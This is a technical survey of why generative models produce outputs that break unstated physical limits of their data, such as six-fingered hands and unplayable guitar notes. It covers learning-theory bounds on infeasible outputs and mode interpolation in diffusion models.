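# Generative models that break the unstated physical limits of the processes behind their data

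## What an unstated feasibility constraint is

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs or pieces of music, and produces new items of the same kind. Most of the examples come from a physical process, like a camera photographing a person or a guitarist playing. Every such process has limits, and a model sometimes produces things that the process could not, even when no training example breaks those limits.

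Hands are the best-known case. A photograph of a young boy trapped under rubble circulated widely online before people learned that it was AI-generated. Part of the evidence, according to *HandEval* (2025), a study of generated hands, was the boy's hand, which appeared to have six fingers. In music, *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) found AI-generated guitar tracks with notes outside the instrument's range of E2 to E6. E2 is the pitch of the lowest string in standard tuning. Pressing a string against a fret shortens it and raises its pitch, so a guitarist can't play anything lower in that tuning. An audio file with a lower note still plays normally, and a listener who has never held a guitar may not notice the error.

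The six-fingered hand is becoming a dated example. In July 2026 the Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Łatwo rozpoznasz obraz wygenerowany przez AI. Ma sześć kluczowych cech* (2026), told readers to stop counting fingers to spot AI images. Generated bodies still have faults, though. *TerraVis* (2026), a study of automatic checks on generated images, includes a picture from the recent model FLUX.2-dev in which the children's hands and arms are distorted. The faults are common in somewhat older models. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, ran 500 prompts for pictures of people, and an automated judge found obvious anatomical errors in 41.7 percent of the images from FLUX.1-dev and 87.3 percent of those from SDXL. Hands lead the list of labelled faults in all five benchmarks that *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares.

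### The record and the process

A data set records the outputs of a process but not the process itself. For example, a guitarist can play the note A2 on the open fifth string or at the fifth fret of the sixth string. *Explicit Note-Event Tokenization and Pitch-Validity Constrained Decoding for MIDI-to-Tablature Transcription* (2026) explains that a sequence of pitches in MIDI, the standard digital format for notes, does not specify which position to use. The sequence leaves out the strings, the frets and the hand, which make some combinations of notes impossible.

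Cameras and measuring devices also impose constraints that their data doesn't record. In a photograph of a building, edges that are parallel in reality converge on a single vanishing point when extended, because all the light reaching the sensor passed through one small opening. The image file stores only colour values. In generated images of buildings, these edges often don't meet at one point, and *ControlVP* (2025) is a tool for correcting them.

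In an electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, three of the leads are related purely because of where the electrodes sit. Lead I is the voltage of the left arm relative to the right arm, lead II that of the left leg relative to the right arm, and lead III that of the left leg relative to the left arm. So II = I + III at every instant, for every patient, healthy or sick. The file stores the leads as separate traces and does not include this equation. *SE-Diff* (2025), a generator of synthetic electrocardiograms, adds a training term to keep the leads consistent with one another.

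A *feasibility constraint* is a condition that every output of a physical process must meet. The *feasible set* is everything the process could produce, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A constraint is *unstated* when the training data obey it but no label, rule or term in the training objective expresses it. For example, in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands and trained an image generator on them. Between about 11 and 16 percent of the generated images, depending on the sampling method, were clear enough to count the fingers and showed the wrong number.

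The definition specifies a "given physical process" because a different process can have a different feasible set. Five fingers is a constraint on the hands that Fu and colleagues photographed, but some people are born with six. Similarly, E2 is the lowest note on a guitar in standard tuning, but a guitarist can tune the lowest string down to D2. The constraint also applies to the hand itself, so a photograph of a fist may show four fingers or none without violating it. Li and colleagues accordingly told their automated judge to ignore fingers hidden by a held object or by the angle of view, and to flag a missing finger only when the hand itself was clearly incomplete.

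### Infeasible, rare and novel

An output is infeasible if it lies outside the feasible set, rare if the process seldom produces it, and novel if it is unlike the training data. People easily confuse these properties, but must distinguish them to decide what a model should avoid.

Something can be novel or rare and still be feasible. If a guitarist plays a chord using a four-finger arrangement that no recording contains, the chord is novel, but playing it proves that it is feasible. A six-fingered hand in a photograph of a real person is rare but also feasible. An infeasible output, meanwhile, can look very much like the training data. A generated hand with one finger too many may match a real photograph in skin, lighting and background, and be wrong only in one small patch.

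Research on image generators often blurs these properties under the word "hallucination". Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, define the set of hallucinations as

$$H_\varepsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \varepsilon\}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability density of real data at the output $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. For their artificial test images this works well. A short program drew each image by placing a triangle, a square and a pentagon in separate columns, each with probability one half, so an image with two triangles has density zero and is also something the program could never draw. For music the definition breaks down. If $q$ describes the music that people have actually made, a playable chord that nobody has yet used has a density at or near zero, and the definition throws it out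 together with the chords that no hand could reach.

Another data set that Fu and colleagues built has the same ambiguity. Its 30,000 rendered images show a tabletop with at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and a generated picture with two apples counts as an error. The rendering program cannot produce two apples, but they would be ordinary on a real table. Either process can legitimately define an error, but a reader has to know which one an error rate refers to.

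Unlike rarity, infeasibility also has no degrees. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (Banad and Sharif, 2026) notes that a generated image that is 95 percent photorealistic is useful, while a generated mask (the stencil that projects a circuit pattern onto silicon) that is 95 percent physically valid is scrap. How much harm a violation does depends on the use. An impossible guitar note spoils a score meant for a guitarist but may do no harm in a film soundtrack, even though no guitarist could play it in either case.

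### Five kinds of constraint

Constraints differ in how much of an output you must check to find a violation, and in how small an error can cause one.

The simplest constraints are *bounds*, which require a quantity to lie between a lower and an upper limit. On any instrument, for example, each note must satisfy $L \le \text{pitch} \le U$. One note is enough to show a violation. *CoComposer* (2025) reports that an earlier composing system, ComposerX, occasionally wrote double-bass notes above the instrument's upper limit, which the paper gives as F4. Voices also have bounds, but these are less exact because ranges vary more among singers than among double basses.

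*Counts* fix how many of something there can be, such as five fingers on a hand or one note at a time from a flute. A count changes in whole steps, so a hand with the wrong number of fingers is off by at least one. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of visible faults in generated images, classes a sixth finger as a count error but a third arm as an anatomy error, because it reserves the count label for small repeated parts. Both are count violations by the form of the condition, since each breaks a limit on number.

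*Joint limits* rule out some combinations of parts in an output, even when each part would be fine alone. Two piano notes may each be easy to play but too far apart for one hand to play together. *Text2Score* (2026), a system that writes sheet music from text descriptions, includes a check that the highest and lowest notes of a piano chord are no more than 15 semitones (an octave and a minor third) apart.

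*Exact relations* tie quantities together by an equation. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, use the shadow of a pole. Light travels in a straight line, so the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on one line. Let the sun in the picture be a horizontal distance $l_1$ from the pole and a height $h_1$ above its top, and let the pole have height $h_2$ and its shadow length $l_2$. The two right-angled triangles along the line of light have the same shape, which gives

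$$l_1 h_2 = l_2 h_1.$$

The identity between the electrocardiogram leads is also an exact relation. A pitch in the middle of a guitar's range can be slightly off and stay in range, but any error in the shadow's length breaks the equation if the other quantities stay the same. Checking an exact relation therefore requires a tolerance, and the violation rate (the share of outputs outside the feasible set) depends on the tolerance chosen.

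*Limits over time* apply to a stretch of the output. A clarinettist has to breathe, and a pianist cannot strike a key again until it has risen far enough for the hammer to strike again. A long wind melody may be playable at every moment but unplayable as a whole because it leaves no room for a breath. Liu and colleagues found this fault in generated wind parts.

Several of these constraints can apply to a single passage at once. A guitar chord has to fit the instrument's range, the number of strings and the reach of the hand, and the hand needs time to move to the next chord.

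### What the training objectives measure

Two families of generator account for most of the cases in this field, and they learn in different ways.

A *next-token model* treats its material as a sequence of small units called tokens. In *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints* (2026), for instance, a melody is a string of note events, each consisting of a syllable, a pitch number and a duration in milliseconds. Given the sequence so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, to make the tokens that really came next as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises

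$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

over the training data, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data. To generate, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

This formula contains only the recorded notes and the probabilities the model gave them. Suppose the next note in a recorded guitar melody is E3, and two models both give it a probability of 0.9. The first model puts the remaining 0.1 on F3, which a guitar can play, and the second puts it on D♯2, a semitone below the lowest string. Their losses at this step are both about 0.105, but the second model will write an unplayable note one time in ten. Over many examples, training does lower the probability of D♯2, because it is never the correct next note, but it does the same to any note that never appears in that context, playable or not.

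A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step with a trained network. For training, the computer takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from 1, where the image is clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. The network takes the mixture $x_t$ and the noise level $t$ and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ of the noise $\epsilon$. Training minimises the average squared error $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$, sometimes weighted by noise level.

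A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture underneath. Solving the mixing equation for $x_0$, with the network's guess in place of the true noise, gives the *predicted clean sample*:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one. The guess that minimizes squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy one, and $\hat{x}_0$ estimates this average. The average is blurry at high noise levels and sharpens as the noise is removed.

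By the same algebra, the training error equals $\lVert \hat{x}_0 - x_0 \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the predicted and real image summed over all the numbers that make up the image, up to a factor that depends only on the noise level. A sixth finger and a slightly wrong shade across a whole wall count equally if their squared differences add up to the same total. Flow-matching models such as FLUX.1-dev, which are closely related to diffusion models, differ little in this respect. In the common variant that Li and colleagues describe, the network predicts the difference between the clean image and the noise, and the loss is again a squared error.

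Neither objective contains a term for feasibility. Unless developers add one or correct the model in later training, the training examples are its only source of information about the limits of the process. A model that matched the data distribution exactly would never break a constraint that all the data obey, as Han and colleagues acknowledge for diffusion models. But real models match it only approximately, and both objectives score the mismatch by its size, regardless of whether it falls on outputs that the process could have produced.

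## Why feasible examples alone do not fix the limits

The training objective has no term for feasibility, so only the ordinary loss discourages violations. It does so weakly, and for some limits no amount of feasible data makes up for that.

### What a violation costs

Take a model $q$ that matches the data distribution $p$ exactly, except that it puts a share $e$ of its probability on infeasible outputs. Every feasible output then has $1-e$ times its proper probability. The data contain only feasible outputs, so the loss on a data item $x$ is

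$$-\ln q(x) = -\ln p(x) - \ln(1-e).$$

The violations therefore raise the loss by $-\ln(1-e)$ nats per output (one bit is 0.693 nats). The increase is about 0.01 nats if one output in a hundred is infeasible, and 0.69 nats if half of them are.

A model's loss on a whole piece of music is hundreds or thousands of nats. In *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained next-token models on complete piano performances and reached a perplexity of 5.98. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this is 1.79 nats a token, or about 1,800 nats for the shortest pieces in their collection, which have 1,024 tokens. Folk melodies are much easier to predict because they are repetitive. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained models on folk melodies, and the best had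 a loss of only 0.405 bits a token, or roughly 150 nats for a tune of average length. Even for these tunes, a violation rate of one percent adds less than one part in ten thousand to the loss.

Much larger differences than that count as small. Yi and colleagues also trained a model that needs less compute. Its perplexity was 5.96, which they call only slightly lower than the first model's 5.98, even though it makes much less use of the distant past of a piece. On a piece of 1,024 tokens, the gap in loss between the two models is 3.4 nats. A model's loss would rise by the same amount if it put 97 percent of its probability on infeasible pieces. Neither model is likely to have done this, but the loss figures alone couldn't rule it out.

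Small errors at each step also add up over a piece. If one token in 10,000 is infeasible, perplexity goes from 5.98 to 5.9806, and about a tenth of the 1,024-token pieces contain at least one violation.

The same arithmetic is a long-known problem in evaluating image generators. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a mixture that draws from a good model 1 percent of the time and from pure noise the other 99 percent. The mixture's loss exceeds the good model's by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, while the losses of different models on images of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats.

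Likelihood training penalises a model far more for leaving out real outputs than for giving probability to impossible ones. If a model gives a real output zero probability, its loss on that output is infinite. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data that fall into separate clusters. Maximising likelihood produces a wide bell that covers all the clusters and puts a lot of probability in the empty space around them. Fitting with either of two other measures produces a narrow bell that covers one cluster and misses the rest. So when a model can't both cover the data and stay within it, likelihood training favours coverage.

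### What a near-perfect fit guarantees

The calculation also runs the other way. Let $d$ be the model's *excess loss*, meaning its average loss minus the smallest loss that any model could have on data from $p$. This is the quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Let $q$ put probability $1-e$ on the feasible set. Dividing $q$ by $1-e$ on that set gives a proper distribution $q_F$, which produces only feasible outputs. Substituting $q = (1-e)\,q_F$ splits the excess loss into two parts:

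$$d = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q_F(x)} - \ln(1-e).$$

The sum is itself a divergence between two distributions, so it can't be negative. It follows that $d \ge -\ln(1-e)$, and therefore

$$e \le 1 - \exp(-d).$$

An excess loss of 0.01 nats caps the share of infeasible outputs at 1 percent, and an excess of 0.1 nats caps it at 9.5 percent. The cap rises to 63 percent at 1 nat and 99.3 percent at 5 nats, where it guarantees almost nothing. The actual share can be lower than the cap because excess loss can have causes unrelated to feasibility. For example, a music model may have a large excess loss because it generates too many waltzes, yet never break a limit.

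Using the bound requires knowing the smallest possible loss, which nobody knows for real data. Henighan, Kaplan and Katz (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, estimated it from how the loss falls as models grow. By their estimate, models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, but images that small can't show whether a hand has five fingers. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1 percent for a piece of 1,024 tokens, the average loss would have to be within 0.00001 nats per token of the smallest possible.

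### Missing or impossible

A chord that appears in none of a million recordings may be impossible to play, or it may be playable but unused. Either case can produce exactly the same recordings, so a model trained only on the recordings cannot tell the two cases apart.

A second source of information, a *validity oracle*, can separate the two cases. The oracle is anything that can tell whether a given output is feasible, such as a rule, a simulator or a person. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, study a learner that has random samples from the data and can query an oracle about any output. All the data are valid, but some valid outputs may never appear in the data. The learner must find a model in a fixed family that almost never produces invalid outputs and fits the data almost as well as the best fully valid model in that family.

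Hanneke and colleagues' simplest example fits a rectangle to data. Suppose a guitarist can reach a distance $x$ to one side of a fixed hand position and $y$ to the other, and the hand's span requires $x + y \le 1$. The feasible set is a triangle. Suppose also that the data fill this triangle evenly, and that each model spreads its probability evenly over some rectangle. The model with the highest likelihood is the smallest rectangle containing all the data, which is the whole unit square, and half of that square is out of reach. Its excess loss is $\ln 2$, for which the bound above allows an infeasible share of exactly one half. More examples would lead to the same square. The largest rectangle that stays inside the triangle has sides of one half and covers only half of the data. It gives the other half zero probability, so ordinary log-loss rules it out. Hanneke and colleagues therefore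 cap the loss on any one example, so that a model can leave out some real examples in order to stay feasible.

LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, provides a more practical example. Every opening brace needs a closing one, and the compiler serves as an oracle. A model that predicts each character from the previous $n$ can't keep track of braces over longer distances. One such model avoids errors by never nesting braces and always closing them within $n$ characters. Everything it writes compiles, but it fits real formulas less well than a model that makes mistakes.

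### The cost of asking

For a box in two dimensions, the learner can try every rectangle whose sides touch data points, sample from each, and ask the oracle about the samples. The number of such boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner that must pick a model from the family needs exponentially many oracle queries, even with unlimited data and computing time.

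An imaginary instrument with $d$ keys illustrates the proof. The recordings contain only single notes, and each key appears equally often. Any chord of fewer than $d/6$ keys is playable, but a chord of $d/6$ or more keys is playable only if all its keys belong to a hidden set of $d/3$ keys. Each relevant model is defined by a set of keys, and its output includes each key in that set with probability one half and no keys outside it. A model's loss is the share of recorded notes it can't produce.

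The best valid model uses exactly the hidden set of keys and covers a third of the recorded notes. To match that coverage, the learner needs a model with at least $d/3$ keys. If one of those keys lies outside the hidden set, it sounds in half of the outputs, and more than half of the chords containing it are large enough to be unplayable, so more than a quarter of all outputs are invalid. A learner allowed at most a quarter invalid outputs therefore has to find the hidden set exactly.

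The recordings don't help, because they would contain the same single notes whatever the hidden set was. The oracle helps only slowly. It accepts every chord of fewer than $d/6$ keys and rejects every chord of more than $d/3$, so only chords of sizes in between give any information about the hidden set. A random construction yields a collection of $e^{d/216}$ possible hidden sets in which any two share fewer than $d/6$ keys. A chord of $d/6$ keys or more fits inside at most one of them, so each question rules out at most one. The learner therefore has to work through about half of the collection to have an even chance of success.

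There are about 22,000 candidates at 2,160 keys and more than $10^{43}$ at 21,600 keys. For the 88 keys of a piano, the formula gives fewer than two, so the theorem is no obstacle at that size. The theorem also describes a worst case by design, since the data consist of single notes and the models generate mostly large chords.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the learner to choose its model from a fixed family. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a family in which model $i$ outputs 0 half the time and the number $i$ otherwise. The data are always 0, and the only other valid output is one secret number. To choose a valid model from the family, the learner has to search for that number, but a model outside the family that always outputs 0 is valid and fits the data perfectly.

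Their positive result generalises this trick. The learner repeatedly fits the best model that gives zero probability to every output the oracle has rejected so far, then samples from the model and checks the samples with the oracle. If all of them are valid, the learner stops and keeps the model. Otherwise it adds the invalid samples to its list and fits again. After a set number of rounds without success, it picks one of its earlier models at random and adds a filter. The filter keeps an output only if at least one later model could also have produced it, and replaces any other output with a known valid one.

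The filter works because the later models had to avoid everything the oracle had rejected. If an earlier model often produced invalid outputs that a later one could also produce, the samples would almost certainly have included some of them, and the learner would not have chosen the later model. Outputs that both models can produce are therefore rarely invalid. The filter also loses little of the data, since it blocks each data point in only one round, the last whose model could produce it.

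The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially, in proportion to $M^2 \ln|Q| / (\varepsilon_1^2 \varepsilon_2)$, where $M$ is the cap on the loss, $|Q|$ the number of models in the family, $\varepsilon_1$ the allowed shortfall in fit and $\varepsilon_2$ the allowed violation rate. Ignoring constant factors, $M = 10$, $\ln|Q| = 100$, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.01$ still give 100 million queries. That is too many for a guitarist to answer, though a program that checks pitch ranges could do it in minutes. The method also assumes a routine that finds the best-fitting model under a list of exclusions, and nobody has an exact one for large neural networks.

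### When the family contains the true distribution

In the instrument and the triangle, no model in the family matches the data. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, ask what happens when one does. If the family contains the true distribution, then choosing the model with the highest likelihood on enough data is sufficient, with no oracle at all. The number of examples needed is of the order of

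$$\frac{\ln|Q| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\min(\varepsilon_1^2, \varepsilon_2)},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $\varepsilon_1$ now measures the distance between the chosen model and the true distribution.

The reason is the same as for the cap on $e$. A model that puts probability on infeasible outputs has less left for the data, so a model that puts none there eventually scores better. Halving the violation rate $\varepsilon_2$ takes at most twice the data, and the dependence can't be much milder than that. Rittler and Chaudhuri also prove that with $1/(8\varepsilon_2)$ examples or fewer, every method that picks from the family fails at least a quarter of the time on some problem. For a violation rate of one in a million, 125,000 examples are too few.

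On this account, infeasible outputs come from a poor match between data and model, not from the data alone. Rittler and Chaudhuri suggest that the favourable case is closer to current practice, because modern model families are so rich. That is plausible, but the guarantee requires more examples for a richer family. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has $\ln|Q|$ of about 11 billion, so guaranteeing a violation rate of 1 percent takes around a trillion examples. Real networks learn from far fewer, so the theorem doesn't explain their success. It also assumes that training finds the best model in the family, which nobody can check for a large network.

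Knowing something about the limit itself also reduces the number of queries needed to achieve validity. If the rule separating valid from invalid outputs belongs to a family of limited flexibility, measured by its VC dimension $D$, the learner can fit a model, query the oracle about samples from it, learn the rule from the answers, and remove the outputs the rule forbids. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that this takes roughly $D/\varepsilon_2$ queries, provided that the models that fit well aren't almost entirely invalid to begin with.

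### Generating and recognising

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, link a model's error rate to an ordinary classification problem. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of plausible but invalid ones. The classification test shows an item that is, with equal chance, a real data item or a random member of $E$, and asks which it is. Any generative model $q$ can take this test by answering "valid" when $q(x) > 1/|E|$. If it misclassifies a share $m$ of the items, then the probability that it generates something invalid satisfies

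$$q(E) \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

In this formula $\delta$ measures calibration: it is the difference between how often real data and the model's own outputs fall above the threshold.

In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of real data below the threshold plus the share of $E$ above it. Each member of $E$ above the threshold has probability greater than $1/|E|$, so their share of $E$ is at most the total probability the model gives them. The share of real data below the threshold is within $\delta$ of the model's probability there. Valid outputs account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest belongs to invalid outputs. Adding these bounds gives the inequality. Likelihood training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just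 by rescaling the probabilities above the threshold.

A calibrated model whose probabilities don't separate valid from invalid outputs must generate some invalid ones. How much this matters depends on the limit. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether a birthday it hasn't seen is correct, and Kalai and colleagues show that it will invent them. Spelling follows patterns, and large models rarely misspell. Finger counts and pitch ranges also follow patterns, so the inequality gives no reason to expect frequent violations as long as the model can represent those patterns.

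Some models can't learn a limit from feasible examples because they see too little context. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After "she lost it and was completely out of" and "he lost it and was completely out of", it sees only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that it gets at least half of such cases wrong. Similarly, a music model that saw only the last few notes couldn't tell whether a clarinettist would run out of breath, because it wouldn't know how long ago the last rest was.

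### Staying valid and covering the data

Feasible examples are sometimes enough. If a learner knows that an instrument can play every pitch within some range, then every pitch between the lowest and highest notes the learner has heard is playable. It never makes a mistake if it stays between those notes, and it can widen its range as it hears more. Fitting a box failed in the triangle example because the feasible set was not a box.

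Much weaker knowledge can also be enough. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) let an adversary choose a hidden set of strings, called a language, from a list that may be infinite. The adversary reveals the strings in that language, and no others, one by one in any order. The learner can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list, but it isn't told which language was chosen. They prove that for every countable list, some algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings. The sets of scores that finite-state checking programs can accept form such a list, so the result covers many musical limits.

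In a slightly simplified version of one of their examples, the hidden set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward, and the learner has seen every integer from −5 to 40. It can't tell whether the set starts at −5 or continues downward, and an adversary can keep it uncertain forever. But 41, 42 and 43 are valid in either case, so the learner can keep generating valid integers without ever finding the limit.

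It does so by giving up everything below −5, some of which may be valid. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that this loss is often unavoidable. If no algorithm can eventually identify the hidden set from valid examples, as is the case for most interesting lists of candidate sets, then no next-token model can eventually produce all of the unseen valid strings and nothing else. With invalid examples as well, both identifying the set and generating exactly its unseen strings become possible for every countable list.

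Later work has quantified how much a learner must give up. A common measure is lower asymptotic density. With the valid strings listed in a fixed order, it is the worst-case share of a long initial stretch that the algorithm eventually produces. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the original algorithm scores zero on some problems. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei first raised the guarantee to one eighth and then to one half, the highest possible for a deterministic algorithm. An algorithm with high density can still leave large gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) instead requires coverage in every sufficiently large region, and by that standard the best generator for one hidden set may have to do worse on another.

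These theorems limit how long a learner can keep making mistakes only when the list is finite, and the learner gets no signal that its mistakes are over. With an uncountable collection, the mistakes may never end. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs one where, for any algorithm, an adversary can ensure that the algorithm never produces a valid string.

Even when a limit is known, a crude method of enforcing it can reduce coverage. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) tests a generator with an added layer that moves invalid outputs to the edge of the allowed region. Every output obeyed the constraint, but nearly all sat within about a millionth of the edge, where the real data don't cluster. On two of the four data sets, the outputs covered 5% of the real data, while another generator under the same constraint covered 20% on one and 70% on the other.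 That generator also reproduced how far inside the limit the real data lie.

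## How diffusion and sequence models produce infeasible outputs

The theorems above show when a model can break a limit, but they don't explain why a trained network draws a hand with six fingers. Most research on that question concerns diffusion models, because researchers can compare a trained network's noise estimate with an exact formula for the ideal one.

### The step between two points

Suppose the training data contain only two values, $a$ and $b$, and each is equally common. Dividing the earlier mixing equation by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives a noisy value $x = x_0 + s\epsilon$, where $s = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ is the noise level. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ came from $b$ is

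$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-b)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x-a)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(x-b)^2/2s^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b-a)(x-m)/s^2}},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between $a$ and $b$. The ideal predicted clean sample is the average of the two values, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat{x}_0(x) = a + (b-a)\,w(x).$$

This is an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that rises from $a$ to $b$. Its slope is $(b-a)^2\,w(1-w)/s^2$. Since $w(1-w)$ is at most one quarter, which it reaches at the midpoint, the steepest slope is

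$$\frac{(b-a)^2}{4s^2}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are one unit apart, the slope is 25 at $s = 0.1$ and 2,500 at $s = 0.01$, so the curve is almost a vertical step near the end of sampling. At $s = 0.01$, it goes from 10% to 90% of its full rise while $x$ changes by only 0.0004.

A neural network's output usually changes more gradually than that. Aithal and colleagues plotted the estimates of trained networks next to the exact ones, and the networks' estimates had a gentler slope instead of the step. On that slope, the predicted clean sample is neither $a$ nor $b$, and a sample can get stuck there.

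For a rough calculation, suppose two neighboring real values of $x$ are 1 apart. As the noise level $s$ falls, a deterministic sampler moves $x$ at a rate equal to the estimated noise. At $s = 0.01$, the ideal noise estimate has a slope of about −250,000 at the midpoint between the two values. Suppose a network's estimate is correct at the midpoint but never changes faster than 100 per unit of $x$. From noise level $s$ onward, a sample's distance from the midpoint can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{100s}$, which is 2.7 at $s = 0.01$. A sample 0.1 from the midpoint at that stage therefore ends at most 0.27 from it, short of the real values 0.5 away.

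### Experiments on clusters

*Mode interpolation* occurs when a model generates samples between two clusters of real data, where no real data exist. Aithal and colleagues first produced it by training a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow clusters, centred at 1, 2 and 3 and each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Of the 100 million samples they generated, some fell between the clusters, where the data have almost no probability. The share of these samples fell as they trained on more data.

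The spacing between clusters also affected how often the model interpolated. With the third cluster moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. The ideal step is steeper across a wider gap, so steepness alone doesn't determine how often a model interpolates. Greater distance reduces interpolation, because at low noise few samples are still in the middle of a wide gap. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours and not along the diagonals.

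In a control experiment, Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact formula for the quantity it estimates, which they could compute because they had designed the clusters. When they ran the sampling again, no samples landed between the clusters, so the fault lay in the network's estimate and not in the procedure that turns noise into data.

In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) directly changed how smooth a network's output is. They trained networks on clusters at 1, 1.5 and 2 with a penalty on large weights, which makes the output smoother. More samples fell between the clusters when the penalty was stronger or the training set was smaller. Some samples still fell there with no penalty.

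They also derived a lower bound on the density that a smooth model must give to points outside the data. The bound uses the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the model's density, which is the noise estimate up to a scale factor. Suppose the density is at least $C$ at the edge of a cluster, the score is never larger than $S$, and it never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance. Then at a distance $\delta$ from the edge, the log-density can have fallen by at most $S\delta + L\delta^2/2$, so

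$$p(x) \ge C\, e^{-S\delta - L\delta^2/2}.$$

With $S = 5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the density is guaranteed to be at least 2 percent of $C$ if $L = 10$, but only 0.00003 percent if $L = 100$. The bound shows that a very smooth model must put appreciable density on infeasible outputs, though a less smooth model may do so too.

Bhosale and colleagues then added a training term that makes the score steeper, which reduced infeasible outputs by up to about a quarter. Most remained, either because the term corrects the smoothing only roughly or because smoothing is not the only cause.

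### From shapes to hands

In the images of a triangle, a square and a pentagon described earlier, Aithal and colleagues found the same shape twice in about 5 percent of the model's outputs. Interpolation between pixels can't explain this, because averaging a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two faint grey squares, and the model drew two solid ones.

Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They took the outputs of its narrowest layer, which holds a compressed description of the image, and mapped them in two dimensions with a technique called t-SNE. Images with one square at the top formed one region, images with one at the bottom formed another, and images with two squares lay in between. This supports their account, but t-SNE distorts distances, so images that lie between two regions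 on the map may not lie between them in the network's representation.

Researchers trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands from 190 people, taken against a plain white background. The model still drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. Two common explanations for such errors are that hands in training images are often partly hidden and that they take up too little of the picture. Neither was true of these photographs, so the result is strong evidence against both.

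The evidence that mode interpolation caused the errors is weaker. Aithal and colleagues had looked for faulty shapes between clusters in the network's representation, but they did not do the same for hands. They relied on the resemblance between an extra finger and an extra square. They also found that the predicted clean sample fluctuates more during sampling when the result is faulty. In a set of 88 correct and 40 faulty hands, a threshold on this fluctuation caught 80 percent of the faulty hands and kept 81 percent of the correct ones. For the shapes, both figures were 95 percent. But the prediction could fluctuate for any reason that leaves the network uncertain, and Aithal and colleagues call mode interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for extra fingers.

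The explanation also has a gap, because nobody has shown that the photographs form separate clusters. Every training photograph shows five fingers, so a six-fingered hand can't lie between a five-fingered cluster and a seven-fingered one. The model would have to interpolate between finger positions, drawing a finger both where one pose has it and where another does. But the people in the photographs were opening and closing their fingers, which should fill in many of the poses between the extremes.

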